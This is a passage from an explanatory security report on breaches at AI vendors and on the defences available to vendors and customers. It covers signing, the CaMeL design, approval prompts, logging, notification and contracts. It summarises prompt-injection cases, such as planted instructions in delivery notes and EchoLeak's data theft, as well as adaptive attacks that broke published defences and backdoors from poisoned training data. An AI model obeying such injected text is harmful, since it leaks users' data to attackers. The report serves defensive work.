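A vendor's promise to delete data gives customers limited assurance because they can't check whether it's kept. Fireworks AI states in its security documentation that it doesn't store prompts or answers for open models unless a customer asks it to. Cornelißen quotes Notion as saying that Fireworks had made this promise in their contract, but that data from the endpoints Notion used "was retained". Both statements could be true if Notion's classification work ran through a different part of the platform, such as batch jobs, which need stored files. Neither company has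 explained the discrepancy.

Retaining no customer data also makes misuse harder to spot. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) notes that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, but OpenAI's existing safety checks for zero-retention customers examine each interaction separately. OpenAI is previewing a system meant to check across interactions while keeping its promise not to retain data.

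### What a signature proves

Attackers published the tampered LiteLLM packages with a stolen long-lived credential. A vendor can avoid having such a credential by using "trusted publishing", in which PyPI recognises a particular automated job in the vendor's code repository and gives it a token that expires after 15 minutes. The vendor also has to run scanners like Trivy in a separate job, because a tampered scanner in the publishing job could use the new token.

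Signing protects the package after it leaves the vendor. The vendor's release system calculates a fingerprint of the file, a short number that changes if anyone alters it, and signs the fingerprint with a private key. The customer's computer calculates the fingerprint again and checks the signature with the vendor's public key. If the check succeeds, the file is the one the key's owner signed.

In the Cursor case, the attacker replaced Anthropic's extension in the store that delivered it to users, without touching Anthropic's systems. Cursor's editor would have refused the tampered copy if it had required a valid signature from Anthropic and had got Anthropic's public key from somewhere other than that store.

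A valid signature doesn't show that a file is harmless. The developer of the counterfeit Postmark connector could have put a genuine signature on every version, including the malicious one. The signature would have helped only customers who noticed that the signer wasn't Postmark. A signature also doesn't help when an attacker controls the publisher's release process, because the process then signs whatever the attacker puts into it. In the SolarWinds attack, the tampered updates carried the company's real signature. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* (Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson, 2022) therefore advises suppliers to protect and regularly review their signing process, and to give customers a way to verify each release.

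A signed record of which source code and which automated job produced a package can expose some of these cases. The LiteLLM attackers uploaded finished packages directly, without using the public code, so their packages could not have had a genuine record of this kind. A customer's software would have rejected both versions if it required one. But the record only helps if someone checks it, and an attacker who gets into the build job can produce a correct record for a malicious package.

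Publishers can sign models in the same way. A model consists of many files, so the publisher signs a list of their fingerprints, and altering any file makes the check fail. If cloud catalogues had required signatures from the original publishers, Unit 42's researchers could not have replaced models by registering abandoned names. However, a signature would not reveal a hidden second task or a backdoor if an attacker had poisoned the training data before the publisher signed the model.

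Signing also doesn't prevent ordinary flaws, so vendors need people to review the code. After the March attack, LiteLLM hired the security firm Veria Labs to audit its gateway and started paying outsiders who report flaws, according to its April *Security Update*. The flaws it fixed included two serious ones that anyone with a valid gateway key could exploit. The audit evidently didn't find every flaw, since in August LiteLLM disclosed the one that exposed vendors' keys.

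### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Filters and training make a model harder to fool, but researchers have repeatedly broken defences that did well in their designers' own tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers proposing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Newer models had much better results in 2026, as the previous section described, but contestants still found ways past every model in the public competition.

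The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, doubts that anyone will ever completely fix prompt injection. It advises developers to use ordinary software to limit the damage a model can do after a successful injection. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a design that does this fairly thoroughly.

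Suppose a shop employee asks the assistant to summarise an order's delivery notes and email the summary to the shopper. CaMeL uses two models. The first receives only the employee's request and writes a short program that fetches the notes, has the second model summarise them, takes the shopper's address from the customer record and sends the email. The second model has no tools, and the program's steps are fixed before it reads the notes, so an instruction in the notes to email the customer list to a stranger can't add a step.

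CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks this information against rules the developer wrote. One rule might require an email address to come from the customer record or the employee. If the address came from the delivery notes, the software would block the email or ask the employee.

On AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that NIST also used, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. The first version of the paper reported only 67%. The extra model calls also cost money. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a support assistant, but AgentDojo's tasks are simpler than much office work, so the drop in completed tasks might be larger in a real business.

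CaMeL is least suited to tasks in which the next step depends on text from outside. If an employee tells an assistant to deal with the morning's email, the first model can't write the program in advance because it doesn't know what the emails ask for. The design also can't guarantee that a summary is true, since malicious text in delivery notes could still make the second model write that the shopper had cancelled the order.

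CaMeL would probably have prevented the theft in EchoLeak if Microsoft had treated loading an outside image as an action that needed a check. It would not have stopped BodySnatcher, in which ServiceNow's software accepted the attacker as an administrator.

### Approval by a person

OWASP's *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025* recommends that a person approve an agent's high-impact actions. This works best when such actions are rare and the approval request shows exactly what will happen. In the earlier example of an altered invoice email, an employee might have noticed the second address if the request had shown the full tool call instead of only "Send invoice to customer?"

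Frequent approval requests make people careless. If the shop's assistant sends 300 emails a day and an employee takes five seconds to approve each, the employee spends 25 minutes a day on a dull task. One forged email in a month would be hidden among about 9,000 genuine ones. The employee will probably approve it, and the shop may be worse off than with no check at all, because everyone assumes somebody is checking the emails.

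Vendors can reduce the number of permission requests by making most actions safe enough to run without approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that running its coding agent in a sandbox, with limited access to files and the network, cut permission requests by 84% in the company's own use. Developers can then reserve approval requests for things like new payment details or a message to an address the shop has never used.

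### Spotting misuse

Vendors can see patterns that no single customer can. In the October thefts that Read and McCarthy investigated, the first misuse was a one-minute sweep that tested stolen keys from several organisations. Each owner would have seen one small request. The vendor could have seen someone trying unrelated customers' keys within the same minute, in the same way and from an unfamiliar place. Attackers can spread such tests over many addresses and hours, but that slows them down.

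Later stages of a hijacking are easier to spot. During heavy use of one key, a second machine made more than a thousand requests in under a minute to find out which models were available where. McCarthy and Ramati describe attacks by AI agents in general as fast but noisy, which gives defenders a chance if they respond automatically.

Foulger describes a case in which the response came too late. On 18 August 2025, Darktrace's software detected someone logging in to a customer's Salesforce account through Drift from an unusual address, exporting data and deleting the export job, all within a minute. The software suggested disabling the account, but the customer had set it to wait for a person's approval. Even an immediate block might have been too late, because the deletion, which came last, was one of the signs that triggered the alarm. Blocking the login would have been in time, but it would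 have risked cutting off the real Drift whenever its address changed.

Such checks require a vendor to log each use of a credential, with its time and source address, and each tool call, decryption and new key. The National Cyber Security Centre also suggests watching for failed tool calls, which may come from an attacker who is still refining a prompt injection. It also mentions saving the model's full input and output. This helps investigators but creates another store of conversations that thieves could steal, so vendors might keep the full text for days and the record of who did what for much longer. Copies of the logs belong in a separate system, where an intruder can't delete them, and customers need access to the parts that concern them.

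### Telling customers

Customers have received their first warning anywhere from hours to more than a week after the vendor first acted. The dates below come from the companies' notices and the reports in earlier sections.

| Incident | Vendor finds or stops the intrusion | Customer hears | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northflank | 30 October 2026 | 30 October | Hours |
| Braintrust | 4 May 2026 | 5 May | 1 day |
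| Drift, to Cloudflare | 20 August 2025 | 23 August | 3 days |
| Fireworks, to Uber | 6 October 2026 | 9 October | 3 days |
| Fireworks, to Notion | 24 October 2026 or earlier | 2 November | At least 9 days |

In Read and McCarthy's cases, thieves tested the keys within 30 minutes and began heavy use of one after four days. A warning on the third day would have reached that customer just in time. At Northflank, users were already reporting misuse on the day of the first notice. A reasonable target for a vendor that holds working keys is therefore to warn customers the same day, even if it can at first tell them little more than which keys to replace.

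European law allows more time. Cornelißen notes that a business has 72 hours after learning of a leak of its customers' personal data to report it to its data protection authority. The vendor that lost the data must tell the business "without undue delay", but the law sets no limit in hours. The 72-hour limit was written for personal data and is far too long for reporting a leaked API key.

Early notices tend to be too narrow. Context.ai notified one customer in March, while other customers' stolen tokens kept working. Braintrust did better. After finding suspicious activity, it immediately locked the affected account and replaced its internal credentials (Paganini, 2026, *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks*). It had confirmed that the breach affected one customer, and three more had reported suspicious jumps in their AI use, but it warned every administrator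 who had stored a key with it, according to SecurityWeek. It told them to replace the key and check the new key's date to confirm the change. Some of them replaced a key unnecessarily, which takes a few minutes.

A useful notice lists the exact secrets at risk. Cursor emailed administrators a list of the keys to replace and asked the companies that issued those keys to revoke them, so that protection didn't depend on every administrator reading the email. It also published scripts for checking a computer for the backdoor. The list of exposed secrets may grow after the first notice. By 17 November, Notion had also reported exposed API keys for other companies' services, according to *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026).

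After a breach, other vendors need details such as the intruder's addresses and method of entry so that they can search their own logs. Zeabur published a full account of its breach, and Railway published a preliminary one with a timeline. According to Read and McCarthy, three of the platforms that disclosed incidents at the start of November (Trigger.dev, Chainstack and Nvidia's Brev) had published no such details by 3 November. Brev's intruder had been active for 16 days.

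## What customers can do

A customer decides what to connect to its vendors' systems, how much each connection can reach and how quickly it can end one, though it can't repair the systems themselves. Suppose the online shop has 150 employees, two of whom look after its computers, and is about to connect the support assistant to its customer records and email. The table lists the main controls, starting with those that give the most protection for the least work. The order and the times are rough estimates.

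| Control | Work to set it up | Case in which it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Spending and request limits | Minutes | Stolen AI keys at Railway |
| Administrator approval for broad access | An hour | Context.ai and Vercel |
| A list of every AI tool and grant | One or two days | Context.ai and Vercel |
| A rehearsed way to disconnect a vendor | Half a day, twice a year | Salesloft Drift |
| A separate, narrow key for each vendor | A few days | Cursor's storage key |
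| Less data, with secrets removed | Days for new data, weeks for old records | Uber, Notion |
| Fixed software versions and delayed updates | A day, then regular upkeep | LiteLLM |
| Alerts on the vendor's account | A few days, then regular attention | Cloudflare's support cases |
| Better contract terms | Weeks, if the vendor agrees at all | Late or narrow breach notices |

### Limiting what a stolen key can spend

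A spending alert notifies someone when the bill passes a set amount, but the vendor keeps answering requests. With a hard limit, the vendor refuses further requests until the next day or month, or until someone raises the limit. A setting called a "budget" may only send alerts. The shop can test this by setting a very low limit on a spare key and checking that requests fail once spending passes it.

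Spending limits are not exact, since a vendor may be slow to add up usage. At the rate of the worst thefts, about $4,200 an hour, a ten-minute lag would let thieves spend another $700. A cap on requests per minute doesn't depend on the bill. In the October theft that Wiz traced in detail, the thieves sent about 800,000 requests in 30 hours, or 444 a minute. A cap of 60 a minute, which is plenty for a shop that gets 20 in its busiest minute, would have limited them to 108,000. If the vendor allows it, the shop can also restrict the key to the one model its assistant uses, which makes the key worth little to a reseller if that model is small and cheap.

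A spending limit also blocks legitimate use. Auth0's *LLMjacking and the Hidden Cost of a Stolen API Key* (2026) warns that this will disrupt automated processes that depend on the model, possibly at greater cost than the stolen usage. If a thief uses up the shop's $500 by nine in the morning, the assistant stops working until someone replaces the key and raises the limit. Separate keys with separate limits help, because a thief who finds the developers' test key can't use it to shut down the live assistant. The shop also needs a fallback, such as a contact form that goes to a person.

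An alert at $100, twice the shop's normal daily spending, is still useful. The fastest thieves would reach the spending limit less than six minutes after the alert, but with slower thieves the staff would have time to act. The shop can also block AI model services entirely in cloud accounts that don't need them, since some of the victims Mandiant described paid for services they had never switched on.

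### Finding and approving every connection

Google and Microsoft let a company's administrators decide which outside applications employees may connect to their work accounts. A sensible setting for the shop would let employees log in to a new tool with their work account, which shares little more than a name and email address, but require an administrator's approval before the tool can read mail, files or customer records. This setting would probably have stopped the Vercel employee from granting Context.ai such broad access.

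Approval works only if it is quick. An employee who waits three weeks for an answer may instead paste the customer list into a personal chatbot account, where the shop cannot see or revoke anything. Promising an answer within two working days would prevent much of this.

The new setting may leave old grants in place, so the shop also needs a list of existing grants, API keys and tools. *AI Integration Security*, which Stevens wrote for the security company Bitsight, describes accounts that stay active after their owners leave and temporary permissions that become permanent because nobody removes them. The shop can get most of the list from the connected-application pages of its email, file and records systems. Those pages don't show API keys that developers created on a vendor's website, or tools that nobody connected to a work account. Expense claims and a search of the shop's code will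 reveal some of these, and asking people will reveal more.

| Tool | Who approved it | What it can reach | How to cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support assistant | Administrator | Customer records, outgoing email | Revoke its tokens in both systems |
| Meeting note-taker | A sales manager, alone | The manager's calendar and mailbox | Revoke it in the email system |
| Slide-making trial | Someone who left in March | Shared files | Revoke it today |
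| Coding agent | Lead developer | Source code, test database | Cancel its API key and its code-hosting token |

The note-taker is the easiest to overlook, especially if the manager uses the free version. Its access comes from the same kind of grant that let an attacker into Vercel.

### Rehearsing a disconnection

David advises companies to practise cutting a vendor off quickly. This is harder than it sounds, because the tokens, keys and data are in different places and the person who set them up may be on holiday. For the support assistant, a reasonable order would be:

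1. Revoke the assistant's tokens in the records and email systems. Pressing "disconnect" in the assistant's own settings isn't enough, because an intruder may control that side, and Context.ai's stolen tokens went on working after the whole product had shut down.
2. Cancel every other key the vendor holds, such as one for a storage bucket or for another company's model. In routine rotation, staff install the new key before they cancel the old one, so that nothing stops. After a suspected theft they cancel first and accept the outage.
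3. Save the logs of what the assistant's accounts did, and look for anything an intruder may have added, such as new users, new keys or rules that forward email. Staff should disable the accounts but not delete them, in case their history disappears too.
4. Replace any secrets that the intruder could have read. After the Drift thefts, Larsen and colleagues told customers to search their Salesforce records for words such as "password" and "key", and to replace whatever credentials they found.
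5. Get a copy of the data the vendor held, then delete it there.
6. Reconnect with new tokens only when the vendor can explain how the intruder got in and what has changed.

The shop should copy its data at the vendor before deleting it. Notion deleted its data at Fireworks before it learned that customer data might be involved. Fireworks could still supply the affected files, but another vendor might not have been able to. Leaving the data in place is also risky if the intruder is still there, so the shop should try to copy and delete it on the same day.

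Uber cut its data connections the day its provider warned it. Notion heard in the evening and cut its connections by the next morning. According to Claims Journal, it took Uber until 13 October, four days after the warning, to establish that the intruder had read its data.

In a simple drill, one employee revokes the assistant's tokens on a quiet morning while another keeps time and writes down what stops working. The shop might discover that its refund confirmations also go through the assistant's email connection. Notion had to switch off its Insights feature when it left Fireworks. Someone who had no part in setting up the assistant should do the second drill, and fifteen minutes seems a fair target for step 1.

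The shop may also have issued its own API keys, for instance to a warehouse that checks orders automatically. AI Stats, a small service affected by the Vercel breach, replaced its internal secrets within two days of Vercel's announcement. It did not replace the API keys that its customers managed, but asked them to do so.

### A narrow key for each vendor

According to CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026), the credentials stolen from Uber's provider did not give access to Uber's other systems, so the separate storage environment limited the damage. A vendor's credentials should also give access to as little as possible within the environment they are meant for.

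The shop's assistant needs to read names, orders and delivery dates. It doesn't need payment details, staff notes about difficult customers, or the ability to change records. For email, some systems offer a permission to send messages without reading the mailbox. A thief who stole a token with only that permission could still send convincing messages in the shop's name, but couldn't search ten years of mail for passwords.

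The vendor chooses which permissions its application requests, and the consent page may offer only "approve" or "refuse". The shop can still limit access by creating a separate user account for the assistant, giving that account access to only the necessary fields, and approving the application from there. The resulting token can normally access only what that account can. If the application is approved from an administrator's account instead, the token may have access to everything.

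David also recommends network restrictions on every key that a company gives to a vendor, so that the records system accepts the assistant's credential only from addresses that the vendor uses. This would probably have blocked the Drift thieves who connected through Tor. The restrictions need upkeep, because the assistant will stop working if the vendor changes addresses without notice. They also provide less protection when the vendor's traffic comes from a cloud company's shared addresses, which an attacker may be able to rent too.

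The shop can restrict its own API keys in the same way, so that the model vendor accepts them only from the shop's gateway. Auth0 recommends a separate key for each program, partly because unusual use is then easier to notice and trace to one program. For connections to Salesforce, Larsen and colleagues also suggest setting sessions to time out, so that a stolen session works for less time.

### Sending less data

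Narrow permissions limit what a thief can fetch through the vendor, but they don't protect the copies the vendor already has. To limit what the vendor holds, the shop's program can look up an order and pass on only the delivery date and status. It can also replace the shopper's name with a code before sending the text, then restore the name in the reply. Scanning each message for anything that looks like a password or key can help too, though such scans won't catch everything.

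Withholding data makes the assistant less useful. For example, an assistant that never sees addresses can't tell a shopper whether a parcel went to an old address. The shop might reasonably let the assistant fetch an address when someone asks about one and leave addresses out of all other requests.

Old records need the same treatment, which takes longer. Cloudflare could have found the API tokens in its support cases before the thieves did. Larsen and colleagues name Trufflehog, a free program that searches for credentials. When the shop retrains a model, 5,000 recent conversations may work nearly as well as five years of them. The intruder in Uber's case reached images of driving licences. If the provider needed each image only once, deleting it after processing would have left far fewer to steal.

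### Fixing versions and waiting before updating

Software that is set to install the latest version of LiteLLM will install a malicious version if an attacker has just published one. To prevent this, developers list the exact version of every package, including the packages that other packages depend on, and the fingerprint of each file, so that the installer rejects anything else. This protected customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged gateway in March 2026.

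Customers do have to update eventually, and waiting before installing a new release makes that safer. Package indexes removed the tampered versions of LiteLLM, Telnyx and Cline within about eight hours, so a customer that ignored all releases less than a day old would have avoided all three. Waiting a week allows more time to detect attacks that are harder to notice. The delay relies partly on somebody else installing the new version first, as FutureSearch did with LiteLLM. Security firms also scan new packages automatically, so waiting would still give some protection even if everyone did it.

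Delaying a release is the wrong choice when it fixes a serious flaw. A customer that held back LiteLLM's August 2026 fixes for a week would have spent that week running a gateway that could leak its vendor keys. Someone therefore has to read the security notices and manually approve urgent fixes.

The shop can keep a connector that runs on its own machines at a fixed version. It can't do this for an MCP server that runs on the vendor's machines, because the vendor can change the server's code at any time. Instead, the shop can save the server's address and tool descriptions on the day of approval, and have the assistant's program stop using the server if either changes. Harmless rewording will cause some false alarms, and the check wouldn't detect a server that starts copying data but keeps the same address and descriptions.

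Staff can take similar care with downloaded models by fetching each one once, confirming the publisher, checking the folder for unexpected programs, recording the fingerprints and storing a copy for all the shop's systems to use. Nobody can then swap the model by registering an abandoned name. The fingerprints are also useful if the site hosting the models is broken into. After its break-in in July 2026, Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. A customer with fingerprints from June could also have checked whether its models had changed, without waiting for the company's investigation.

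### Watching the vendor's account

Uber's systems missed an intruder who had its vendor's valid credentials, and an alert that looks only for failed logins or unknown users will miss this kind of theft every time. The shop has to ask whether the assistant's account is doing what the assistant normally does, which is easier to answer for a program than for a person. If the assistant reads about 300 orders a day, one at a time, useful alerts might cover:

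- a connection from an address that the vendor doesn't use
- more than 100 orders read in ten minutes
- a request for a list of everything the records system contains
- any bulk export

The request for a list may give the most warning. At Cloudflare, the attackers requested a list more than four days before they exported anything.

The right numbers depend on the business. Auth0 recommends measuring normal usage over different periods first, because a peak at the end of the month may be ordinary. For the shop, a big sale could easily set off the rule about 100 orders, so that alert should go to a person. The assistant has no reason to run a bulk export, so the shop can let software suspend the account when one starts. An automatic response is probably the only one a firm this size will manage at three o'clock on a Sunday morning.

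### What SOC 2 reports and retention promises cover

Vendors often answer security questions with a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm assesses the vendor's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report always covers security, and the vendor chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or the accuracy of its processing. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the accountants also test whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and list any cases where they did not.

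Such a report is decent evidence that a vendor does routine things, like closing the accounts of people who leave. But the vendor defines which systems the report describes, and can leave out its subcontractors' controls. A report on an inference service might therefore not cover research machines at another cloud company, where the second Fireworks intrusion began. The report also covers a past period, and the accountants usually test samples. A logo on the vendor's website doesn't include these details, so the shop should read the report itself, especially the description of the system, the exceptions, the treatment of subcontractors, and the list of controls that the vendor expects its customers to run themselves.

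A "zero data retention" promise covers prompts and answers, but it may apply only to some of the vendor's features. It generally doesn't cover files uploaded for testing or training, stored secrets, OAuth tokens or billing records.

A promise to delete prompts does not cover account information either. A breach at Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used, exposed details of OpenAI's users, including their approximate location, browser and organisation or user ID. OpenAI then removed Mixpanel from its production services.

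David would ask an AI vendor what it holds and what else it can reach. For each feature it plans to use, the shop could ask more narrowly which data is kept after the request, where it goes and how many days it stays there.

### Contract terms and legal duties

Standard contracts tend to be vague on the points that matter most after a hijacking. Four are worth raising:

- **Notice.** The vendor should warn the shop within 24 hours of suspecting that a secret or customer data is at risk. If the contract says "confirmed", the warning may come weeks later. The notice should go to an address that someone reads at weekends, and include what the shop needs to search its own logs. Braintrust's email to customers contained signs of the intrusion and repair steps, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*.
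- **Subcontractors.** The shop needs a current list, warning of additions and a way to leave if it objects. The vendor should remain responsible for what its subcontractors lose.
- **Deletion.** A useful clause gives a number of days, names the features it covers and includes logs, backups and any model trained on the shop's data.
- **Fraudulent use.** Many vendors hold the key's owner responsible for all charges. The shop could ask to owe nothing beyond its spending limit, or nothing after it reports the theft.

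The last point is unsettled. After the Railway thefts, refunds depended on the vendor. Law in the EU and the United States limits what cardholders owe after a thief uses their card, but there is no such general protection for customers whose API keys are stolen. Even with a good clause, a customer may recover little, since software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees. If the shop pays $6,000 a year for the assistant, it might recover at most $6,000 after losing its entire customer database.

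In the EU, the law supplies some of these terms. DORA, a regulation on digital resilience, requires financial firms to have a written contract that describes every service and states whether the vendor may subcontract important ones (Advisera, *Article 30*). NIS2 covers mainly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors such as energy, health and online marketplaces, so a shop that sells only its own goods is probably outside it. Covered organisations must manage their suppliers' security and report significant incidents within 24 hours, in more detail within 72 hours, and finally after a month (EdLaw, *Cybersecurity risk-management measures and reporting obligations*). The GDPR applies to nearly every business that handles personal data in the EU. It requires a contract with any vendor that processes such data, and businesses must report breaches within 72 hours unless harm to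 people is unlikely. The European Commission has proposed allowing 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches (CMS, *The EU’s digital omnibus*). The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but talks have to wait for the European Parliament's position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). No duty had changed by 3 November (Diario Sabemos, *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD*, 2026), so businesses should still plan for 72 hours.

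### What small customers can do without the vendor's agreement

A shop with 150 employees has almost no chance of changing a large AI vendor's contract, so the advice on contract terms is of little use to it. Most of the other controls don't need the vendor's agreement. Within its own systems, the shop can approve and list its connections, create a limited account for the assistant, remove data from what it sends, stay on fixed versions, keep copies of models and practise disconnecting.

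Some controls are available only if the vendor offers them. A customer can't set a hard spending limit where none exists, or restrict a credential to the vendor's IP addresses if the vendor won't publish them. Detailed logs may cost extra. A small customer can't demand these features, but it can compare vendors before it signs, while it is still free to choose another. Vendors with equally good models may differ a great deal in the controls they offer. If none offers a hard spending limit, prepaid credit with automatic top-up switched off caps spending in much the same way.

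Customers need the vendor's consent to get refunds, faster notice or a say over subcontractors. The GDPR gives small customers in the EU some help. A vendor that handles personal data for them may use subcontractors only with their authorisation, and must delete or return the data when the service ends, however little they pay. But vendors usually get this authorisation through their standard terms, and a customer that objects to a new subcontractor may have to leave.

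The shop can also connect fewer of its systems to the assistant. If the assistant sees only order numbers and delivery dates and hands every refund to a person, some shoppers will be annoyed and staff will have more work. That may still be the better choice if the vendor's terms are poor and its access to connected systems can't be narrowed, at least until the shop has seen how the vendor handles its first serious incident.
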